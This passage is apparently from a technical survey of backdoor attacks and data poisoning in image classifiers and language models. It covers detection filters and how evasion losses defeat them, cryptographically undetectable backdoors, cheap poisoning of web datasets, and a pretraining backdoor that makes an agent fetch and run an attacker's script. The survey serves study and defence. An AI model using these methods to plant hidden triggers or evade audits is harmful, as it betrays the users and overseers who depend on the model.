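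The firm can do this by adding copies of training images with the trigger inserted and the label changed to a wrong one. In a test on MNIST, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered digits.

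They also trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. It did so for 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

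A backdoor can partly survive retraining. A user who needs a detector of Swedish signs might download a backdoored US detector, keep its early layers and retrain the rest on clean Swedish images. In one experiment, the retrained detector classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Some neurons in the retained layers were active only when the trigger was present, in both the US and the Swedish detector.

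### The trace in the latent representation

A defender might use those neurons to detect the attack. Suppose an attacker has added a yellow square to some photographs of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". A network trained on them gives them the same label as real speed limit signs, but it recognises the real signs by the features of a speed limit sign and the altered ones by the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. The two groups should therefore have different latent representations. In 2018 two teams built filters that use this difference, both intended for a builder who trains the network but doesn't trust the data.

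Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, took all the training images with one label and found the direction v along which their representations vary most. If R(x_i) is the representation of image i and R̄ is the average, the image's outlier score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

They removed the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images they expected, and trained a new network on the rest.

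Suppose 95% of the images labelled "bird" are real birds and 5% are planes with a trigger. Each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the groups' averages are 12 units apart. This gap raises the total variance along the line between the averages to about 7.8, so v points along that line. If the birds' average is at 0, the overall average is at 0.6. A typical bird scores 0.36 and a typical plane scores 130.

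Tran and colleagues proved that this method separates the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group and ε is the share of poisons. In the example, the squared distance is 144, above the required 120. A smaller share of poisons would require a larger distance.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in one class were enough to create a backdoor that worked on about 90% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The same filtering method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, where the trigger made too little difference. Training amplifies the trigger in the representation because it reliably predicts the label.

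Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, instead reduced the last hidden layer's activations for each class to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters. More than 99% of the poisoned images ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones. But the algorithm always produces two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Their relative size is one clue, since a clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a class with 10% poisoned images splits about 10 to 90. The defender can also train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If those images were labeled "speed limit" and the new network classifies most of them as "stop sign", the original labels were probably false.

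A user who has only the finished network can try to remove its backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, ran backdoored networks on clean inputs and removed the least active neurons first. The first neurons removed affected neither ordinary accuracy nor the backdoor. The next group responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and pruning beyond that group reduced ordinary accuracy. Stopping once accuracy had fallen by about 4% reduced the success of a face recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, a speech recognition backdoor from 77% to 13%, and a traffic sign backdoor from 98% to 35%.

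Liu and colleagues then attacked their own defence. They trained a network so that clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, which left no dormant neurons for the defender to remove. To counter this attack, they followed pruning with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning hardly changes neurons that clean inputs don't activate, but it does change those that clean and triggered inputs both activate. The combination weakened or eliminated every backdoor they tried.

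### Training a network to hide its backdoor

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) presents a more general attack on the representation. The attacker controls training and adds a term for evading detection to the objective, much as attackers at test time add one to get an altered image past a detector.

Let H(x) be the latent representation of x. A second network, the discriminator D, receives H(x) and estimates whether x contains the trigger. B(x) is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and L_D is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss. The attacker trains the classifier f to minimise

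$$L(f(x),\, y) \;-\; \lambda\, L_D\big(D(H(x)),\, B(x)\big)$$

and at the same time trains the discriminator to minimise L_D. For triggered inputs, y is the label the attacker wants. The classification loss therefore teaches the classifier both its ordinary task and the backdoor, while the term with the minus sign rewards it for representations that the discriminator can't tell apart.

Suppose half of the inputs contain the trigger. A discriminator that assigns 99% probability to the right answer has a loss of 0.01. If triggered and clean inputs have identical representations, it can do no better than 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. With λ = 1, hiding the trigger completely therefore lowers the classifier's objective by 0.68, which offsets a rise of up to 0.68 in its classification loss. A larger λ gives hiding more weight.

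The attacker doesn't have to know which detector the defender will use. Spectral filtering and clustering both rely on some difference between clean and backdoored examples. If a trained discriminator can't find one, a simpler statistical test probably can't either.

Tan and Shokri put a white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and gave those images the attacker's label. They used VGG and DenseNet networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after the defender filtered the data and trained a new network on the rest.

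| Network and data | Spectral filter, ordinary poisoning | Spectral filter, evasion term | Clustering, ordinary poisoning | Clustering, evasion term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

With the evasion term, the spectral filter left more poisons in three of four tests than removing the same number of images at random would have. In the fourth test, VGG on CIFAR-10, it left 47% of the poisons, compared with about 54% for random removal. The clusters for VGG on CIFAR-10 had almost no relation to which images were poisoned, although under ordinary poisoning they had matched the split between poisoned and clean images almost perfectly.

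The pruning test used a method from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence that reconstructs a likely trigger and removes the neurons whose average activation the trigger changes most. Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender had reconstructed the trigger perfectly. For the VGG network trained with the evasion term, pruning removed the backdoor only after accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen to about 20%, where guessing gives 10%. With ordinary poisoning, pruning removed the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy.

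The evidence on pruning is more limited than that on filtering, because pruning had already failed on two of the four combinations of network and data without any evasion term. On DenseNet with traffic signs, where pruning had worked, Tan and Shokri adapted the attack to this defence by training the network to keep the backdoor's signals but make them much weaker, so that pruning removed useful neurons first. The backdoor's success rate then rose as pruning went on.

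These attacks show that a defender shouldn't filter data using representations from a network that someone else trained. They don't refute the claims made for the two filters, because Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assumed that the attacker could corrupt the data but not control the training. In Tan and Shokri's tests, the filters worked well on networks trained in the ordinary way on the same poisoned images. A defender who can train a new network after filtering can usually train one beforehand too, and use it to filter the data. That option isn't available to a user who can't train a network at all, for whom pruning matters more.

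An attacker who controls only the data can also evade the spectral filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. In each test, the defender knew which class to check, and the filter removed 135 of its images. In most cases it removed none of the poisons, although 135 images picked at random would have included about 17. The paper attributes this to the lack of separation between its poisons and the other images in the class.

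### An attacker who changes only the loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that builders train models on their own computers with trusted data, but use loss code that an attacker has modified. They call the attack blind because the attacker has to finish the code before training starts and never sees the data, the training or the resulting model. The attacker knows only the general task and the kinds of model that people use for it.

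While the model trains, the code makes triggered copies of the builder's inputs, assigns them the attacker's labels and computes a loss on them. The stored data remain clean, so a filter has no poisons to find there. The code then returns a combined loss:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\, \ell_{main} + \alpha_1\, \ell_{backdoor} + \alpha_2\, \ell_{evasion}$$

The main loss is the builder's own. The backdoor loss measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's labels to triggered inputs, and the optional evasion loss measures how easily a particular defence would detect the backdoor.

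The weights α are hard to choose in advance. If they are badly balanced, the model fails to learn either the backdoor or its real task. An attacker who controls the training can try several values, but a blind attacker can't. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code compute the weights during training. It takes the gradient g_i of each loss and finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length:

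$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\;\; \alpha_i \ge 0$$

If two losses have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2) and weights a and 1 − a, the squared length of the combined gradient is a² + 4(1 − a)². This is smallest at a = 0.8, which gives a combined gradient of (0.8, 0.4). A small step against this gradient lowers both losses at the same rate, 0.8 per unit of step size. Equal weights would give (0.5, 1), which lowers the first loss at a rate of 0.5 and the second at 2. The method prevents the loss with the larger gradient from dominating. If the shortest combination has length zero, as it does when the gradients point in opposite directions, no small step can lower both losses to first order.

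In a test with two backdoors in one model, the automatic weights gave 96.0% accuracy on the main task, compared with 94.5% for fixed equal weights, and raised backdoor accuracy by one to two points. These gains were small, and the method's main advantage for a blind attacker is that it needs no trial runs.

The table shows the main results for models attacked during training. In every case except the two-digit numbers, the builder started from an already trained model, and the attack took place during further training.

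| Real task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Accuracy on the real task, without and with the backdoor | Accuracy on the hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (ImageNet) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| Recognise objects (ImageNet) | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | A pattern of pixels | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
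| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Call the review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |

In three of these cases the backdoor does more than force one wrong label on an altered picture. With a backdoor, a model that reads the amounts on cheques could multiply the digits, and one that counts the people in a room could identify them. The film review backdoor doesn't require the attacker to alter an input, since anyone who mentions Ed Wood in a review activates it.

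### Evading each kind of defence

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov sorted the known defences into three families and attacked at least one from each. They used ImageNet, with a small pattern of pixels as the trigger.

Neural Cleanse was tested as an example of the defences that search for triggers. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image, and treats an unusually small patch as a likely trigger. The evasion loss trains the model to resist the patches that this search finds, apart from the real trigger. Neural Cleanse then found only a patch that was larger than the one it found in a model without a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.9 points, to 68.2%, and the backdoor worked 99.9% of the time.

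SentiNet served as the example of defences that look for abnormal behaviour inside a model. It finds the region of an image that most influences the model's answer and checks whether that region has the same effect when pasted onto other images. The evasion loss penalised the model for focusing on the trigger, so SentiNet highlighted other parts of the image. Adding this loss reduced accuracy on images without the trigger by only 0.3 points, and the backdoor still worked almost every time.

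The third family of defences uses differentially private training to limit the effect of unusual examples. This can work against data poisoning because poisoned examples are rare, but the blind attack's code adds the backdoor loss to every batch of training data. The attack succeeded 99% of the time without an evasion loss, and ordinary accuracy was 66%, the same as for a model with this defence and no backdoor.

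The paper claims that such an attack can evade any known defence, which is more than these tests show. For pruning, spectral signatures and activation clustering, the paper relies on the argument that an evasion loss can make the representations of triggered and normal inputs similar, as Tan and Shokri had shown for an attacker with more control.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest checking the computation instead of the model. A computational graph records the operations that lead from the input to the loss. The attack has to run the model on triggered copies of the inputs as well as the originals, which adds operations to the graph. An expert could inspect and sign the graph produced by clean training code, and the builder's software could then compare the actual graph with the signed one at every training step. Checking only some steps isn't enough, because the attack can work even if its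 code runs only part of the time.

This protection assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the signed graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to install the backdoor without changing the graph, but they built only a prototype. The protection also wouldn't detect poisoned data, because they go through the normal operations, or help a user who receives a finished model from someone else.

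### Backdoors compared with universal perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation, such as the adversarial patch Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a single change that makes an ordinary model misclassify many different inputs. The attacker has to add it to the input at test time, as with most backdoor triggers. But a backdoor also requires the attacker to interfere with the data, code, training or weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore consider an ordinary pixel-trigger backdoor strictly worse for the attacker than a universal perturbation in the access it requires.

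Training access has to bring some other benefit, such as a smaller trigger. An adversarial patch usually has to cover a noticeable part of the picture, while a backdoor can use a single pixel. The attacker can also choose a trigger that is convenient or looks innocent, instead of using whatever pattern happens to fool the model. And a backdoor can make the model do something more complicated than give one wrong answer, such as identify the people in a photograph.

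If a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally, the attacker doesn't need access to inputs at test time. For example, the name "Ed Wood" already appears in some film reviews, so an attacker who wants his films to score well would benefit from strangers' reviews that mention him. A universal perturbation lacks this advantage because the attacker has to add it to the input.

Adversarial training against a budget of 8/255 covers triggers that stay within this budget, but not a trigger that changes a pixel from black to white. Gu and colleagues also argued that backdoors would remain a threat even after researchers had solved adversarial examples. A backdoor relies on a network's ability to recognise a feature of an input and respond to it. Networks need this ability for their ordinary tasks, so it isn't a flaw that training could remove.

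A small trigger doesn't prove that someone tampered with a model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found backdoor-like triggers in models that nobody had attacked. Activation clustering couldn't distinguish sets of images containing these triggers from clean sets, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious. Neural Cleanse has a related problem because it essentially searches for adversarial patches.

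### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The evasion terms described so far worked against particular detectors, and a better detector might still find the backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient algorithm can detect some backdoors if certain cryptographic problems are hard. In the paper's example, a bank pays another firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

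One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The firm adds a procedure that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid for the message, it reverses the classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves as before on them.

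If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, even with the altered classifier's code and weights. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But someone with the code and weights may notice the procedure that checks signatures, so the construction hides the backdoor's existence only from users who can only query the classifier.

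The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights g_i are random and stay fixed, and the builder trains only the output weights w_i:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

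The dishonest firm follows this method exactly, except that it chooses the "random" weights so that, for a secret vector k, every ⟨g_i, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore of the answer. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, and after a shift of 3.5 it becomes cos(2π × 3.6), or −0.81.

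To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these weights from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is infeasible if the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. That problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on the difficulty of finding them. A spectral detector that found the backdoor would therefore break this cryptography. But anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can obtain k by subtracting one from the other.

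The result limits how well robustness can be certified. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that method. The attacker can then produce a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an honest one. An efficient test that accepted the robust classifiers and rejected the vulnerable ones would distinguish them, so no such test can exist. An efficient certifier that never makes a false claim would have to refuse the honest classifiers as well.

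Randomised smoothing doesn't contradict this, because its certificate covers a new classifier, which the defender builds by taking a vote of the received classifier's outputs on noisy copies of each input, and not the received classifier itself. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar remedy. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, averaging removes the backdoor without anyone having to find it. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise in response makes the classifier less accurate.

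Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rewritten, at about the same size, so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent won't change such a network, however long the user fine-tunes it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor by using a known structure in the correct answers. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear rule F, then F(x) = F(x + r) − F(r). The defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input looks random on its own, so a trigger in x no longer reaches the model intact. The labels of photographs have no obvious structure of the kind this method needs.

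### How far the proofs apply

Builders usually train all the layers of a network, so the proof for random Fourier features doesn't cover most models in use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to networks whose first layer is random and outputs fewer values than it receives. For backdoors up to a certain strength, the altered and honest models are so similar statistically that an auditor couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited computation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern trained networks by planting a backdoor in their weights, but the claim that no practical test would find it is only a conjecture, because the distribution of trained weights is unknown.

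*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that attackers who can only poison the labels cannot install a backdoor if the rule deciding which inputs trigger it is too hard for the defender to learn. If training on a set of labelled examples installs this rule in a model, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure.

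Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the key was easy to learn from examples, but both stayed at chance when learning it was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which real defenders often lack. It also doesn't cover the attackers in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, who tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly.

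### Recent defences and adaptive attackers

Many recent defence papers report tests against adaptive attackers, but these attackers often control only the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on the tendency of networks to learn poisons faster than ordinary images. Its adaptive attacker makes poisons that the network learns more slowly. On CIFAR-10, the resulting backdoor worked 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it. But this attacker can't interfere once the victim has the data, so the threat model excludes an evasion term in the training loss.

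*TimeGuard* (2026) tested its defence for time-series forecasting models against an attacker who added two evasion terms to the objective for generating triggers. The defence remained effective, and the extra terms seemed to make the attack harder to carry out. Here too, the attacker used the terms to craft the poisons, not to change the victim's training.

Defences that repair a finished model can also fail against attackers who control only the training data. Fine-tuning on clean data mainly corrects a model's behaviour on similar inputs. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) designed triggers that move images into regions where clean data are scarce. The backdoors worked more than 99% of the time before any defence. After fine-tuning, their success rates were 50 to 85 percentage points higher than those of the strongest earlier attacks, and the pruning defences tested identified no neurons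 to remove.

Wang and colleagues did nearly the opposite of Tan and Shokri, who moved triggered inputs towards the clean ones to escape detectors. An attacker who expects both a detector and fine-tuning may have to compromise between escaping detection and surviving fine-tuning, which is a reason for defenders to use both.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a defence against an attacker who controls the loss. The defender has a language model that someone else fine-tuned, the original model, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of the original. For each token (a word or part of a word), the method measures how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the early layers' weights act on that token, compared with the changes in the clean versions. The token with the most unusual score is the suspected trigger. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method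 ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

On two small language models, the method correctly named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It still succeeded for 12 of 14 when the attacker left the first six layers unchanged. The attacker then added the defender's own measurement to the training loss:

$$L_{task} + \lambda \sum_{l \le 8} \sum_{M} \big\| \Delta W_l^M\, x_l \big\|_2^2$$

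Here ΔW is the change in a weight matrix M of layer l, and x_l is the original model's representation of the trigger token at that layer. The added term penalises exactly the changes the method is meant to detect. At every penalty strength Khilar tried, the method failed on both backdoors tested, while the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change.

This is a small test, with two trigger phrases and one training run for each setting. The penalty also didn't erase all the evidence. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but another token had a higher score elsewhere, and the method reports only the highest score across all the places it examines. Khilar tried to fix a similar problem by adjusting each place's score for how much it varies among clean models, but the method then found only three of eight ordinary backdoors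 instead of all eight.

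## Poisoned web data and the number of documents an attacker needs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker has to get into the builder's code. Most other poisoners only need to get examples into the training data, and papers on poisoning usually assume they can. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this with little money or skill.

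### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images is expensive and sharing them can raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the list was published. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the old addresses.

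At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its roughly 408 million images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year or less. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. New datasets have the same problem because they take so long to collect that some domains expire before release. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images had already expired and were on sale for less than $1,000.

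The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, so they must pick addresses whose captions suit their purpose. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training a model on it to match images with text. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a filter for unsuitable images flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time.

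### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Training datasets, however, use Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots of the whole site. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot process reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently.

The snapshot process goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. If it reached an article five hours after starting last time, it will probably reach that article after about five hours next time. Carlini and colleagues could predict this time to within about 30 minutes for most articles. From 18 months of past edits, they estimated that well-timed changes could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

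These figures don't account for bans or limits on how fast people can edit, so an attacker is unlikely to reach them. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents wouldn't have to reach them.

### Fixes and the search for real attacks

One defence against attackers who buy expired domains is to check each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the image file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, who then began publishing hashes for six of the datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program.

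Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who checked hashes would lose the other 1.8 million, including any that a website had only resized. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the snapshot in random order, or holding it back so that editors have time to undo malicious changes. They estimated that giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious changes they catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal. Hashes and delays would do little to protect general web crawls, which have no trusted original and no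 editors.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both their owner and their images, and the only match belonged to a domain trader who showed adverts. This search would have missed an attacker who broke into a website or edited Wikipedia. The later studies below are experiments, so they don't show whether anyone has attacked such a dataset in practice.

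### A fixed share or a fixed number

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Earlier research on poisoning this text had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. If D is the number of training tokens and ℓ the average length of a poisoned document, a share s requires

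$$n = \frac{sD}{\ell}$$

documents. Developers commonly train larger models on more text, so n would grow with the model. If the attacker instead needs a constant number of documents, the share nℓ/D shrinks as the dataset grows.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

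| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would require about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues also trained the smallest model on half as much text, 6 billion tokens, of which 250 documents make up 0.007%. Across all these runs, the poisoned share varied by a factor of 43, with similar results.

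### What the 250 documents did

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much it raised the perplexity of the generated text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Big)$$

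Here p_t is the probability of the t-th token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

They trained 72 models, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three runs of each configuration. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. This backdoor therefore needs between 100 and 250 documents, and the number could still vary with model size within that range.

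Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model put security flaws into code, spread false claims, reveal private text or take harmful actions as an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* points out that their result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a much larger model steal data.

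They tested compliance with harmful requests by poisoning the fine-tuning data instead. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. A formula they fitted to their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

### What later training removes

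Souly and colleagues tested how further training on clean data affected another backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after the trigger. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 training steps. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean examples, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

They then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not have such examples.

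Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training process. Their attacker can add documents to the pretraining text but knows nothing about the model or the rest of its training. The attacker wants the trigger to make an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it on the user's computer. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time.

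One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might type in an ordinary request. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in plain prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair, rather than showing an agent obeying the trigger.

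Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, first by fine-tuning on examples, then by training on preferences, and finally by reinforcement learning. With the file-path trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final rate on a single try was 50.9%. Documents that imitated conversations reached only 3.2% in 32 tries, and the rare string reached 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

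Clean training may have left the backdoor in place because nothing in it contradicted the rule. Hu and colleagues suggest that the plain documents teach the model a belief, which later training on tool use doesn't correct.

### Limits of the constant-number rule

Hu and colleagues' main attack used about half a million short documents (0.1% of 100 billion tokens), far more than 250. They also tried smaller numbers of documents with the rare string, training each model once on about 25 tokens per parameter. The table shows how often the attack succeeded within 32 tries after all the clean training.

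| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also gave 0% at all three sizes. This doesn't refute the result for gibberish, because the behaviour is harder to teach and Hu and colleagues measured it after much more training. Their documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each. A fairer comparison with Souly and colleagues' 420,000 poisoned tokens is 2,500 of these documents, or 500,000 tokens, which still gave at most 1.4%.

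The bottom row fits neither rule well. If an attacker needs a constant number of documents, the results should have been similar at every model size, while if the attacker needs a constant share of the data, the attack should have worked best on the smallest model, which had the least clean data. But each cell is a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference. At a 0.1% share, three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

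The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how often attacks succeed. *Localize-and-Detect (2026)* reports fine-tuning experiments with 50 or 100 poisoned examples at two learning rates. At the higher rate, 16 of 36 attacks succeeded at least 60% of the time, but none reached that level when the rate was halved.

Extra clean data can strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network on 500 MNIST digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. The network labelled 9.8% of patched test digits from the other classes as 7. When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%.

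Without the clean digits, every 0 in the training data had both a patch and the label 7, so the network could associate the label with the shape of the 0. With the clean digits included, only the patch distinguished the 0s labeled 7 from the other 0s. In a similar test on a language model, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raised a backdoor's success from 0% to 72%. A defender who tests suspicious data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, which is more likely in fine-tuning on a narrow task than in pretraining.

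An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does seem to need a share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how random corruption raises a language model's perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For fixed constants, ten times as much clean data would reduce the damage from a set number of poisoned documents by a factor of about 10^a. This is consistent with the image poisons of Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues, which did little harm once part of the data was clean.

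### Getting documents past the filters

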